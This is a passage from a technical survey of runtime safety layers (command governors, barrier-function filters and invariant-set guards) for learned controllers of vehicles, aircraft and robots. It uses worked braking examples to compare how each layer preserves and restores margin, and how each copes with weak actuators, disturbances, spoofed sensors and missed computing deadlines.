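The second system was an overhead crane with limits on its position, force, swing angle and payload position. The explicit governor was the slowest to respond but needed almost no computation. The backup barrier function followed the original controller most closely, and the new filter came in between. With a 5 s simulation, the backup method took 5.6 times as long to compute as the new filter.

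### Turning a safe set into a barrier

A guard's safe set gives a yes-or-no answer, but a filter needs to know how far inside the set the state is. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, get this number by scaling the set. The Minkowski functional γ(x) is the smallest factor by which the set Ω can be scaled and still contain x. It is 0 at the origin and 1 on the edge, so they define

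h(x) = 1 − γ(x)

This works for a linear system with a convex control invariant set Ω that has the origin in its interior. If an input u keeps a state z in Ω, then half of u keeps half of z in the half-sized set. The smaller input is also allowed if the input limits are convex and include zero. So there is always an input that stops h from falling.

For a small example, a cart moves along a track with position p and speed v. The controller sets a new acceleration every second, up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The safe set is

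|v| ≤ 1, |p| ≤ 2, |p + v/2| ≤ 2

The last expression is where the cart stops if it brakes to a standstill over the next second, which it can always do from inside this set. Dividing each quantity by its limit gives

γ = the largest of |v|, |p|/2 and |p + v/2|/2

At p = 0.8 m and v = 0.4 m/s these are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, so h = 0.5. As in the sampled filter described earlier, h at the next step must be at least (1 − s) times its current value.

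| s | Lowest h allowed at the next step | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 m/s² |
| close to 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 m/s² |

Smaller values of s make the filter brake earlier without changing the safe set.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues tested the method on an electric motor that needs a new input every 150 µs. They solved the quadratic program in advance for 127 regions, and the worst-case computing time was 28 µs. Lowering s from 1 to 0.2 made the interventions earlier and smoother. They also extended the method so that the filter can bring the machine back after it leaves the safe set. They reserved an outer part of a larger robust set as a recovery zone, which leaves a smaller set for normal operation. They showed recovery only in simulation, on a chain of five inverted pendulums.

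For nonlinear machines, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines barrier functions with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The combined method can cover the largest safe set, but its computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Barriers that steer a governor

A barrier function can also decide how a governor moves its target. In *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, Nakano, Garone and Notomista leave the inner controller in place and treat only the target's velocity as an input. They merge all the safety margins into one function H with a soft minimum, a smooth function slightly below the true minimum. The barrier condition on H then has the form aᵀw ≤ b, and the nearest permitted velocity to the desired ρ is

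w = ρ − (max(0, aᵀρ − b)/‖a‖²) a

No solver is necessary, and w = 0 is always permitted. In the vehicle example, the loop is braking at 1 m/s², so u + w ≤ 0 lets the target advance at up to 1 m/s, whereas the explicit governor stops it. The formula also turns the target aside at an obstacle, so designers don't need to add a hand-tuned push away from the obstacle. In simulation, a two-joint robot arm got past a circular obstacle and reached its goal from all 20 starting positions.

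*Control Barrier Corridors* (Arslan and Atanasov, 2026) converts barrier functions into a set of targets from which a governor can choose. The result depends on matching the controller's speed of response to the barrier. Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and moves at κ times the distance to its target. With h as the distance to the wall and α(h) = γh, the barrier condition permits targets up to 2γ/κ metres ahead. If γ = κ, the farthest permitted target is at the wall. If γ = 2κ, it is 2 m behind the wall. The robot's present speed satisfies the barrier condition, but a governor that held this target would drive the robot into the wall. The paper proves that for convex barrier functions and matching rates, every permitted target is safe and stays permitted as the robot approaches it. Merging several convex functions with a soft minimum can destroy the convexity the proof requires.

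### The layers compared

| | Command governor | Barrier-function filter | Invariant-set guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | the target | the input | which controller is in charge |
| When it acts | when holding the requested target would eventually break a limit | when h would fall too fast | when the next state would be outside the safe set |
| What engineers need beforehand | a stable inner loop, and its safe target–state pairs or a Lyapunov function | a valid barrier function, or a backup controller to derive one | a backup controller, and a safe set or a simulation to replace it |
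| Computation while running | a few multiplications up to a quadratic program; simulations for some nonlinear loops | a formula or small quadratic program; a simulation as well for backup barriers | a set check or a simulation |
| Behaviour at the edge | the target stops and the inner loop carries on | the input is just strong enough to stop h from falling | the backup controller takes over completely, and may chatter |
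| If it finds no safe choice | it keeps the last target, which is still safe if the model and disturbance bounds hold | the program has no solution and the software needs a separate fallback; a valid barrier function prevents this | it uses the backup controller, which has no guarantee outside the safe set |

Hobbs and colleagues compared guards and filters on a simple simulated machine, testing each with a stored safe set and with a simulated backup path. All four versions operated in similar regions. Guards and filters differed mainly in behaviour, with filters intervening more gradually. Using a stored set rather than a simulation mainly changed what the engineers had to prepare.

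### Choosing a layer

A governor fits best when a trusted inner loop already exists and the unverified part is a planner or operator that sends it targets. This is common in aircraft, where changing a certified control law is expensive. A governor is a poor choice if the learned controller itself closes the loop.

A filter suits a learned controller that issues inputs directly and often has to work near a limit, where a guard would keep taking over. The filter needs a valid barrier function, actuators strong enough to satisfy it, and, for the standard quadratic program, a model in which the input enters linearly.

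A guard is a good choice when engineers trust their recovery manoeuvre and expect to use it rarely. It can also handle models in which the input enters nonlinearly, because it never calculates a corrected input. The machine and anyone on board must be able to tolerate the sudden takeover.

A filter makes smaller corrections than a guard but may make them more often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares a backup barrier filter, model predictive shielding and a guard called gatekeeper. Model predictive shielding tests a takeover only at the next step, while gatekeeper also tests later switching times and lets the learned controller continue if any of them works. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and possibly more.

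In one test, a robot had to pass through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it. The backup controller drove the robot into a side pocket. In the other test, a car drove in a clear lane while an obstacle moved in the next lane.

| Layer | Steps with unchanged input, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Steps with unchanged input, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
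| backup barrier filter | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The first two layers kept sending the robot back to the pocket. Gatekeeper kept it there until the obstacle had passed once, then let it continue. Counting unchanged steps penalizes the filter heavily, because a tiny correction counts as much as a complete takeover, but the filter also failed to finish the hallway task. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on predicting the original controller and the obstacle up to 10 s ahead, whereas the shield needs to predict the original controller for only one step. The results are averages of five simulated trials per scenario.

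### Stacking two layers

Layers can complement each other if each one's assumptions allow for what the other does. In Liang, Cai and Vasile (2023), *Control Barrier Function for Linearizable Systems with High Relative Degrees*, a barrier program steers a governor's target around obstacles. A simple barrier function is enough because the program sets the target's velocity directly. A dynamic safety margin then slows the target if the machine might stray from it by more than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The program can also make the target meet deadlines, but the machine lags the target and may miss them.

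A filter and a guard can also work together. If the guard's safe set contains the filter's, the guard stays inactive in normal operation and can take over if the filter's optimization problem has no solution. If the guard's set is smaller, the guard may take over while the state is still well inside the filter's set.

Putting an input filter underneath a governor is riskier, because the governor predicts how the inner loop will respond to a constant target and the filter changes that response. In the previous section's table, the vehicle at 1.0 s is 6.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 3.4 m/s. The governor holds the target at −1.10 m because it predicts that the vehicle will brake at up to 2 m/s² and just touch the limit. If a filter below the governor limits braking to 1 m/s² to keep a tall load from tipping, the vehicle hits the obstacle at more than 2 m/s, even though both layers work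 as designed. Keeping the governor's last target does not help, because that target is no longer safe. To prevent this, engineers have to include the filter's braking limit in the governor's predictions.

A filter can also remove the stability that a governor relies on. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is the rate of change of x₁. The original loop remains stable if its gain rises or falls by a factor of about 2.5. The added filter keeps x₂ between −30 and 30. While the filter is active, it alone determines x₂, so the controller can no longer correct an error in x₁, and the gain margin falls to zero. The simulated system still reached its goal from every starting point shown, because the filter was active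 only part of the time. But a governor that assumed the original loop's response would be wrong while the filter was active. A controller that accumulates past errors can have a further problem, because the errors keep building up while the filter overrides it.

Autenrieb and colleagues apply the barrier condition to the target, using a model of the complete loop, which makes their layer a barrier-based governor. The control law stays unchanged, but the loop behaves somewhat differently because the issued target now depends on the machine's state, which creates a second feedback path. They prove that the loop still settles near an operating point, at no less than a chosen rate, if the target does not react too strongly to changes in the state.

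## How margin is measured and restored

Engineers use the word "margin" for at least five different quantities:

- the distance to the limit at this instant
- the value of h, which tells how far the state is inside the safe set
- the time left until the backup controller must act
- the largest disturbance that the machine could still withstand
- the gain margin, the factor by which the response to a command can differ from what the designers assumed before the loop fails

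All five can be calculated for the vehicle coasting at 6 m/s towards an obstacle 8 m away. The last two columns assume that full braking starts immediately.

| Time | Distance to obstacle | h | Time until it must brake | Largest steady push towards the obstacle | Smallest usable share of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.0 m | 4.4 m | 0.73 s | 2.75 m/s² | 45% |
| 0.50 s | 5.0 m | 1.4 m | 0.23 s | 1.4 m/s² | 72% |
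| 0.73 s | 3.6 m | 0 m | 0 s | 0 m/s² | 100% |

When the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set, it is still 3.6 m from the obstacle, but the other four margins have run out.

### Why values of h cannot be compared

Many functions describe the same safe set. With D for the distance to the obstacle, h = D − v²/10 is the distance to spare, in metres. The function √(10D) − v is the speed to spare, in metres per second, and it is zero on exactly the same edge. The two functions can even disagree about which of two vehicles is safer:

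| | Distance to spare | Speed to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m away, moving at 6 m/s | 4.4 m | 2.9 m/s |
| 3 m away, standing still | 3.0 m | 5.5 m/s |

Similarly, measuring h in centimetres instead of metres makes its value 100 times larger, but a filter with α(h) = 2h behaves exactly as before because both sides of the barrier condition grow by the same factor. Comparing an h of 440 on one machine with an h of 0.5 on another therefore doesn't show which machine is closer to violating its safety constraint.

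The sign of h and the point where it reaches zero are both meaningful. In *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) state the general relation that h lies between two increasing functions of the distance to the edge. Without those functions, nobody can convert a value of h into a distance. The set-based barrier of Wabersich and colleagues runs from 1 at the origin to 0 on the edge, but it measures a fraction of one particular set. To compare machines, engineers need a physical unit or a ratio such as the disturbance divided by the largest tolerable disturbance.

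### Preserving margin and restoring it

A layer preserves margin if it stops the margin from falling as far as it otherwise would. It restores margin if the margin rises again afterwards. Three numbers, all for the same event and in the same unit, cover both:

1. the lowest margin with the layer minus the lowest margin without it
2. the time from the first intervention until the margin is back at a level chosen in advance
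3. the margin finally reached

Inside the safe set, a barrier-function filter never requires h to rise, and with α(h) = 2h it lets h halve every 0.35 s. The guard's full braking holds h at zero until the vehicle stops. In the ordinary braking example, both layers prevent a collision but leave the vehicle with almost no room, so the second number is infinite for any useful level of margin. The margin returns only if something else, such as the learned controller, backs the vehicle away.

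### Brakes that deliver 80%

Suppose the brakes deliver only 80% of what the layer commands. Full braking then gives 4 m/s² instead of 5, but the layer still uses 5 in its calculations.

The guard brakes fully when 3.6 m remain. The vehicle needs 4.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(36 − 2 × 4 × 3.6), or about 2.7 m/s.

The filter that Hess and colleagues run on this vehicle starts 6.6 m from the obstacle and commands 5(1 − 2h/v). With the weak brakes, the barrier function changes at the rate

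ḣ = −1.6h − 0.2v

instead of −2h. The last term keeps draining h even near the edge. Because the filter measures the state continually, it notices that the vehicle is too fast and brakes harder, but this makes up for only part of the fault. Numerical integration puts the vehicle on the edge of the supposed safe set at about 3 m/s, with 0.92 m left. From there the filter commands full braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

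Either layer avoids the collision if its designers assume only 4 m/s² of braking, which makes the safe set D ≥ v²/8. The guard then acts at 4.5 m and the filter at 7.5 m. The layer must still command 5 m/s² to get 4. If the guard commanded only 4 m/s², the vehicle would brake at 3.2 m/s² and again hit the obstacle at 2.7 m/s. With a guard, a vehicle that gets a fraction φ of the assumed braking hits the obstacle at v√(1 − φ), whatever value the designers assumed. The filter's commands must be scaled up in the same way.

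In the next table, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the true stopping distance, v²/8.

| Layer | Lowest margin | Gain over no layer | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4.5 m | – | 6.0 m/s |
| guard designed for 5 m/s² | −0.9 m | 3.6 m | 2.7 m/s |
| filter designed for 5 m/s² | −0.2 m | 4.3 m | 1.4 m/s |
| guard designed for 4 m/s² | 0 m | 4.5 m | no impact |
| filter designed for 4 m/s² | 0 m | 4.5 m | no impact |

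When the brakes are healthy, the reserve makes the guard designed for 4 m/s² stop the vehicle 0.9 m earlier than necessary.

A command governor must build its reserve into the target. For the position loop from the section on governors, without its acceleration limit, the highest safe target from rest at −8 m is −1.12 m, because the loop overshoots by 16% of the distance travelled. If the vehicle accelerates normally but brakes at 80%, the overshoot grows to 22%, and the vehicle would run 0.4 m past the limit. To prevent this, the governor would have had to stop the target 0.33 m earlier, at −1.45 m. It must hold this reserve before the fault occurs, because a scalar governor cannot pull the target back afterwards.

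### How much error in the gain each design tolerates

The weak brakes are a case of a general result in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026), which multiplies the filter's correction by a factor κ. For a linear system with one flat limit, the set stays invariant for every κ of 1 or more. For any κ below 1, the machine violates the barrier condition whenever the filter is active, by (1 − κ) times the proposed input's shortfall. The same algebra applies to the vehicle, where κ = 0.8. The vehicle violates the condition but stays inside the set for more than a second after the filter first acts. Even so, the plain filter has no guaranteed tolerance for a weak actuator.

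Stability can require a different range of κ. Suppose a filter with γ = 2 limits a vehicle driven by a position loop to 2 m/s, and its corrections are 10% too strong. The vehicle stays within the speed limit, but the position loop commands more acceleration the farther the vehicle is from its target, so the correction and its 10% excess also grow with distance. At 44 m, the excess is just enough to hold a resting vehicle in place. A vehicle that starts from rest farther away moves away from its target and never stops. If the corrections are too weak, the vehicle reaches its target but exceeds the speed limit on long approaches, so only an exact correction avoids both faults.

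Mousavi and colleagues show that the active filter behaves like an extra feedback loop around the original one, so engineers can calculate its gain, phase and delay margins with standard tests. Phase margin is the tolerated shift in timing, expressed as an angle, and delay margin is the tolerated delay in seconds. In the flight-control example of Autenrieb and colleagues, the gain margin vanished while the filter was active, and the phase margin fell from 47° to about zero. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) explains that filters complicate certification because the usual margin definitions assume a linear controller, and a filter makes the controller nonlinear. The paper therefore looks for a single linear controller that is both safe and stable and has proven gain and phase margins.

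Lyu and colleagues study a different error, in which a factor σ multiplies the whole input, including the learned controller's part. They compare the plain filter, the filter with Krstic's doubled correction, and their own improved version. The range of σ that a filter tolerates depends on what happens at the edge of the safe set.

| At the edge | Plain filter | Doubled correction | Improved version |
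|---|---|---|---|
| the machine drifts outward and the proposed input pushes outward | 1 or more | ½ or more | ½ or more |
| the machine drifts outward and the proposed input pushes inward | 1 or more | 1 or more | ½ or more |
| the machine drifts inward and the proposed input pushes outward | ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | ½ or more |

In the last row, a stronger actuator is the danger, because it amplifies an unsafe proposal.

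The improved version needs more control effort. In one of their examples, the system ẋ = −11.1x − 1 + σu must keep x at zero or above. The controller proposes u = 10.1x + 1, which is just sufficient when σ = 1, so even the doubled filter leaves it unchanged. If σ is 0.9, the state crosses x = 0 and leaves the set. The improved version applies an input of 3 there instead of 1, so the state moves inward even when σ is ½.

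These ranges assume that the actuator can supply the extra input. In the braking example, doubling the correction makes the filter command full braking once h falls to v/4. With brakes at 80%, this is early enough to avoid the collision, even if commands cannot exceed 5 m/s². With brakes at 50%, the vehicle needs 7.2 m to stop, but the filter still does not act until 6.6 m, so the vehicle crashes.

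### Returning from outside the set

Outside the safe set, h is negative and the barrier condition requires it to rise. With α(h) = 2h, the deficit should halve about every 0.35 s, but the vehicle cannot brake hard enough to achieve this. If it is moving at 6 m/s and is 0.5 m too close to stop, the condition requires braking at 5(1 + 2 × 0.5/6), or about 5.8 m/s², which exceeds the vehicle's maximum of 5 m/s². Full braking only holds the deficit constant until the collision.

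The set D ≥ v²/10 is the largest safe set, so even a better layer could not return the vehicle to it from outside without breaking a limit. Any state that allowed such a return would already belong to the set. The vehicle can return to the enforced set only if that set is smaller, so that some braking is kept in reserve.

Suppose the brakes are healthy but the layer uses the set D ≥ v²/8. The vehicle is on the edge of this set, travelling at 6 m/s and 4.5 m from the obstacle, when the obstacle slides 0.6 m closer. A guard brakes fully at 5 m/s². The vehicle is back in the set after 0.51 s and stops 0.3 m short of the obstacle. The margin h = D − v²/8 is −0.6 m at its lowest, compared with −4.5 m without a layer, so the guard raises the lowest margin by 3.9 m.

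The barrier condition requires less braking, only 4.8 m/s² at first, and a vehicle whose filter enforces it hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. The deficit in h halves at regular intervals but never reaches zero. At standstill, h is the distance to the obstacle, so if h is still negative when the vehicle should be stopping, the vehicle has already hit the obstacle. An exponential return to the safe set is useful only if there is some room between the edge of the set and the actual limit.

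Wabersich and colleagues create this room for linear systems by using a recovery zone. They take a set that is robustly invariant under an artificial disturbance and use a scaled-down copy of it as the safe set. The input that would have countered the artificial disturbance is then available to bring the state back. The scale must be large enough that this input can take the state into the safe set from anywhere in the larger set. A larger artificial disturbance allows return from farther out but leaves less room for normal operation.

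In their simulation of five inverted pendulums, the safe set was 90% of the larger set in every direction. The filter had to remove at least 30% of any deficit in each 0.1 s step, so the deficit at least halved in two steps. The pendulums started outside the safe set and received random commands, and the filter brought them back in all the runs shown. According to their comparison, barrier-function filters also have such a recovery mechanism, but ordinary set-based guards and predictive filters do not. A guard with a strong backup controller can still recover, as the vehicle does above, but its invariant set alone does not guarantee recovery.

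An error in the gain can limit how far the state can stray and still return. In the example from Lyu and colleagues, if σ is 1.2, the motion is ẋ = 1.02x + 0.2. The state returns from between −0.196 and 0 but diverges below −0.196. With their improved version, the state returns from any distance if σ is at least ½.

### The contraction margin

In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) design the backup controller to restore margin at a known rate. They criticize earlier backup methods for using a check that gives only a yes or a no, without a rate of convergence.

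The backup controller, which they call the recovery mode, has a reference path that it can follow exactly. Let L be the distance between the machine's state and this reference. A metric, which assigns weights to position, speed and the other state variables, defines the distance. The recovery mode is contracting if it shrinks L at a rate of at least γ:

L(t) ≤ e^(−γt) L(0)

The recovery tube contains all states with L ≤ r. Engineers must check beforehand that contraction holds throughout the tube, that the whole tube lies within the machine's limits, and that the recovery mode never needs more than the actuators can supply. The learned controller doesn't have to pass these checks, but the guard must switch to the recovery mode before the state leaves the tube.

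Now add a disturbance or model error that can move the state away from the reference at a speed of up to d. The distance then changes at a rate of at most

−γL + d

On the edge of the tube, recovery reduces L at γr and the disturbance increases it by at most d. The machine therefore stays in the tube if

d ≤ γr

Berrueta's group call γr the robustness margin of the tube. The machine eventually settles no farther than d/γ from the reference.

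For example, a tube with a radius of 1 m and a recovery mode that contracts at 2 per second tolerates disturbances of up to 2 m/s. The guard switches to the recovery mode at the tube's edge. The margin is the distance to that edge, r − L, where r is the tube's radius and L is the state's distance from its center.

| Disturbance | Time until the margin is 0.5 m | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.35 s | 1 m |
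| 0.5 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.75 m |
| 1 m/s | never quite | 0.5 m |
| 2 m/s | never | 0 m |

The table contains the second and third numbers of restored margin, both of which engineers can calculate before the machine runs. The ratio d/(γr) can also be compared between machines, because changing the metric's unit scales d and r by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

Two vehicles that brake equally hard keep the difference between their speeds, so full braking does not contract. To get a contraction margin, the backup controller has to correct deviations from a reference, for example by braking harder when the vehicle is too fast, which again requires spare braking force.

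The margin is smaller in practice for two reasons. First, if the recovery mode cannot follow its reference exactly, the mismatch counts as an additional disturbance. Second, the guarantee applies to the weighted distance, so the ordinary distance can grow at first. If the metric weights one direction up to nine times as heavily as another, the ordinary distance can temporarily triple, because the metric sums weighted squares.

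Berrueta and colleagues also convert the margin into time. Let V = L²/2, which equals r²/2 on the edge of the tube. If V is rising at rate V̇ under the learned controller, and its second derivative never exceeds c in size, the state will stay in the tube for at least

(−V̇ + √(V̇² + 2c(r²/2 − V)))/c

Suppose the state is 0.6 m from the reference in the 1 m tube and moving outward at 0.5 m/s. Then V = 0.18, V̇ = 0.3, and with c = 1 the formula gives 0.55 s. This is conservative, since at constant speed the state would take 0.8 s to reach the edge. The learned controller can run unchanged for 0.55 s before the guard must check again. The group tried this rule in simulated drone flight and on a full-size racing car.

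## When the guarantee holds: the safety argument premise by premise

A safety layer's guarantee follows from an argument with seven premises:

1. The constraints exclude every state in which the machine does harm.
2. The safe set is invariant under the inputs that the layer can issue.
3. Disturbances stay within the assumed bound.
4. The layer has the right estimate of the machine's state.
5. The actuators carry out the layer's commands.
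6. The layer checks often enough and finishes each computation in time.
7. The learned controller cannot affect the layer.

If all seven premises hold and the machine starts inside the safe set, the layer has an input at each check that keeps the machine in the set until the next check. It issues that input if the learned controller's proposal is unsafe. The same reasoning applies at the next check, so the machine never does harm, whatever the learned controller proposes.

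Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, set out a safety argument for aircraft that fly with a neural network behind a barrier-function filter. The filter is worth adding only if it is easier to verify its properties, together with the simpler properties still required of the network and the vehicle, than to verify the unfiltered system.

### Constraints that miss the hazard

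A safety layer enforces only the limits engineers have written into it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation behind a lead aircraft. The layer keeps the two aircraft a minimum distance apart and the wingman inside the test range. Neither limit keeps the wingman out of the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, where the wingman can lose control if it lingers.

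The analysis includes a rule to keep the following aircraft out of the lead's wash: it must stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds. But a quick pass through the wash may be harmless, so the rule is used only to shape the reward during training. A safety pilot on board has to notice violations and take over.

Engineers could make every such rule a hard constraint, but the constraints must be compatible. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections moves at 6 m/s and is 3.6 m from the obstacle, so it must brake at 5 m/s². If another car follows so closely that braking harder than 3 m/s² would cause a rear-end collision, no input satisfies both limits, although each has a valid barrier function. To satisfy both, the layer would have to keep the vehicle at least 6 m from the obstacle at this speed. Rowanhill's group therefore requires evidence that the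 filter can satisfy all its barrier functions together.

A proof about the safe set cannot reveal hazards that nobody listed. To meet one of the US military's airworthiness criteria, engineers must show that software does not contribute to hazardous events. According to Rowanhill and colleagues, the argument for the filter only partly meets this criterion because it is limited to the hazards that the constraints rule out.

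### A set that is not invariant

The filter described earlier works at 6 m/s but lets the vehicle crash from 15 m/s, because its barrier function ignores the braking limit. Such errors are harder to find when the barrier function is a neural network, because training adjusts the network at sampled states and the barrier condition may fail between them.

Learned filters can still do very well in tests. *FAITH* (2026) trains one for systems with many state variables. Controllers trained behind the finished filter had safety rates of 99.98% in one environment and 100% in another. Even the 100% rate is a test result and does not prove that the set is invariant.

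One way to get a proof is to pair the training program with a verifier, which searches for states where the condition fails. The training program adds each counterexample to its data and retrains, until the verifier finds none or time runs out. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) explain in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* why this eventually takes too much computation. The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with Hamilton-Jacobi grids. Checking a single path through the same space takes only about as many points as checking one variable.

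They therefore verify the barrier function while the machine runs, and only for states it could soon reach. At each observation, a monitor computes a region that contains all of these states and checks the barrier condition throughout it. If the condition might fail somewhere in the region, the monitor gives a warning and can start a fail-safe manoeuvre.

The proof requires each check to look h + 2ε seconds ahead and finish in less than ε seconds, where ε is the time between the monitor's observations of the machine and h is the warning time it needs. The vehicle takes 1.2 s to stop from 6 m/s, so a monitor that observes it every 50 ms would have to look 1.3 s ahead in each check.

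Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a satellite rendezvous and report little overhead. But engineers learn about a flaw in the barrier function only during operation, when the fail-safe may have to end the mission. Some warnings are also false, because the predicted region includes states that the machine will never visit. The fail-safe manoeuvre needs its own safety proof.

### Disturbances beyond the bound

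In the section on barrier functions, a robust design allowed for a slope that adds at most 0.5 m/s² to the vehicle's acceleration. Suppose the real slope adds 1 m/s². A guard with the robust safe set starts full braking 4 m from the obstacle, but the vehicle needs 4.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

A larger bound would prevent this collision, but it would also make the vehicle keep a larger distance on every road. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the margin to the errors that occur. Their method is for machines whose dynamics are unknown and may change, for which they consider strict invariance often unattainable.

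A learned model predicts h at the next step, and the controller may only choose inputs for which the prediction exceeds a margin. The margin comes from past prediction errors. If a parameter δ is 0.05, for example, the margin is the size that 95% of past errors did not exceed. After each step, the method updates δ:

new δ = δ + γ(α − L)

Here α is the target rate of failed predictions, γ is a step size and L is a loss:

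- L = 0 if the latest error was within the margin.
- L = 1 if the error exceeded the margin but the machine broke no limit.
- L = 1 + βc if the error exceeded the margin and the machine broke a limit, where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1.

With α = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and β = 10, a good prediction raises δ by 0.0005 and a harmless miss lowers it by 0.0095. A violation of severity 0.5 lowers it by 0.0595, which enlarges the margin much faster. The standard method has β = 0, so every miss lowers δ by 0.0095, however severe the violation. In all of Wu and colleagues' experiments, their version had less frequent and less severe violations.

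The guarantee is much weaker than invariance, because it bounds only the long-run frequency and average cost of violations. If a controller acts 20 times a second, a permitted frequency of 1% allows 720 violating steps an hour. That may be acceptable for a temperature limit that a motor can briefly exceed, but not for a vehicle that crashes the first time it breaks its limit. The method also constrains h only one step ahead, so h must already account for the stopping distance.

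### Wrong state estimates

Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor reads 1 m too long. A guard that should brake 3.6 m from the obstacle brakes at 2.6 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 1 m, they can add 1 m to the required distance. The vehicle then stops 2 m early if the sensor reads 1 m too short.

Redundant measurements can reveal larger errors. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), published by NASA, recommends that a monitor confirm that its inputs are valid. It gives the example of aircraft receivers that compare redundant GPS signals and flag a faulty one.

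An attacker can choose the error, so a bound on ordinary sensor noise gives no protection. Statistical checks on a single sensor can also fail, for example if the attacker replays genuine old readings. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, trust no individual sensor and assume only that the attacker controls at most s of them. At each step, their filter works as follows:

1. Take every combination of sensors that leaves out s of them.
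2. For each combination, look for a state that would explain its recent readings and the inputs issued since, allowing for bounded noise.
3. Discard the combinations that no state can explain.
4. Choose the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for all the remaining states.

At least one combination contains only uncompromised sensors, so the filter always accounts for the true state. If two distance sensors read 8 m and 5 m and at most one is false, the filter must allow for both distances. At 6 m/s and with α(h) = 2h, the longer distance requires no braking and the shorter one requires 2.7 m/s², so the vehicle brakes at the higher rate. An attacker can therefore make the vehicle stop while an obstacle is still far away, but cannot make it hit one.

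This protection requires enough sensors that any s of them can be removed and the rest still determine the state. Tan and colleagues assume that their drone has two measurements of each horizontal position and velocity. An attacker who controls both measurements of the same position defeats the filter, because velocity alone does not determine the drone's position.

The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 15,504 with 20 sensors and up to five under attack. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) looks for ways to enforce the same condition with less computation. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems.

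The possible states can also require contradictory inputs. For example, if a drone might be at either edge of its permitted area, moving outward in each case, no single input is safe. Tan's group proved safety only by assuming that the filter always has a solution, which they say is hard to verify in general. For some attacks, no input removes the risk. Their filter commanded zero velocity when it found no solution, and it kept the drone safe under attack both in simulation and on a real drone.

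### Actuators that fall short

Rowanhill and colleagues show that the filter issues a safe command, but the vehicle is safe only if the actuators carry that command out. Slow brakes can prevent this, as can the weak brakes discussed in the previous section. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, a vehicle moving at 6 m/s travels another 1.2 m before it starts to slow down. If the guard ignores this delay, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

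Designers can include a known delay in the safe set, which raises the distance required at 6 m/s from 3.6 to 4.8 m. The layer can find unknown faults by comparing the deceleration it commands with the deceleration it measures. But a guard may go for months without braking, so the first sign of a fault could come in an emergency. Regular test braking would reveal the fault earlier but would cause some wear and lost time.

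### Late computations and gaps between checks

A machine can become unsafe between two checks. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, define what engineers have to prove about this. They grade situations as safer, safe, unsafe or bad. The learned controller runs only in safer situations, and the backup controller takes over when the grade drops. The proof has two parts:

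- The time between checks is short enough that the layer never misses a bad situation.
- The backup controller brings the machine back to a safer situation within a set time, without passing through a bad one.

In one example, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 6.25 m to stop from top speed. The safety grade depends on how much distance the vehicle has beyond this stopping distance, measured in seconds of travel. Suppose a situation is graded safer with at least 0.3 s to spare and bad with less than 0.1 s. At top speed, these thresholds are 9.25 m and 7.25 m from the crossing.

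If the layer checks every 0.3 s, a coasting vehicle can be 9.3 m from the crossing at one check and 6.3 m at the next. By then it has skipped two grades and can stop only 5 cm before the crossing. If the layer checks every 0.1 s, it detects the change at 8.3 m and can stop the vehicle about 2 m before the crossing.

Nigam and Talcott automate the proofs with a solver that searches for a permitted combination of speeds, positions and accelerations that breaks the rule. Recovery was hard to prove because the thresholds merge as the vehicle slows to a stop, so they also count very slow or very distant vehicles as safer. The strictest version of the timing rule, which requires the layer to detect every change of grade, can take the solver too long to check, so they offer weaker versions. More frequent checks by the layer make the proof easier but give its computer less time for each one.

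The computer can also miss a deadline, which leaves the machine running under the old input. A simple timer can then trigger a fallback that needs no optimisation, such as full braking, a predictive filter's stored plan or a governor's last target. The safe set must allow for the delay before the timer acts. In their car-following example, Nigam and Talcott reserve enough distance in safer situations for two wrong assessments in a row.

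### Keeping the learned controller away from the layer

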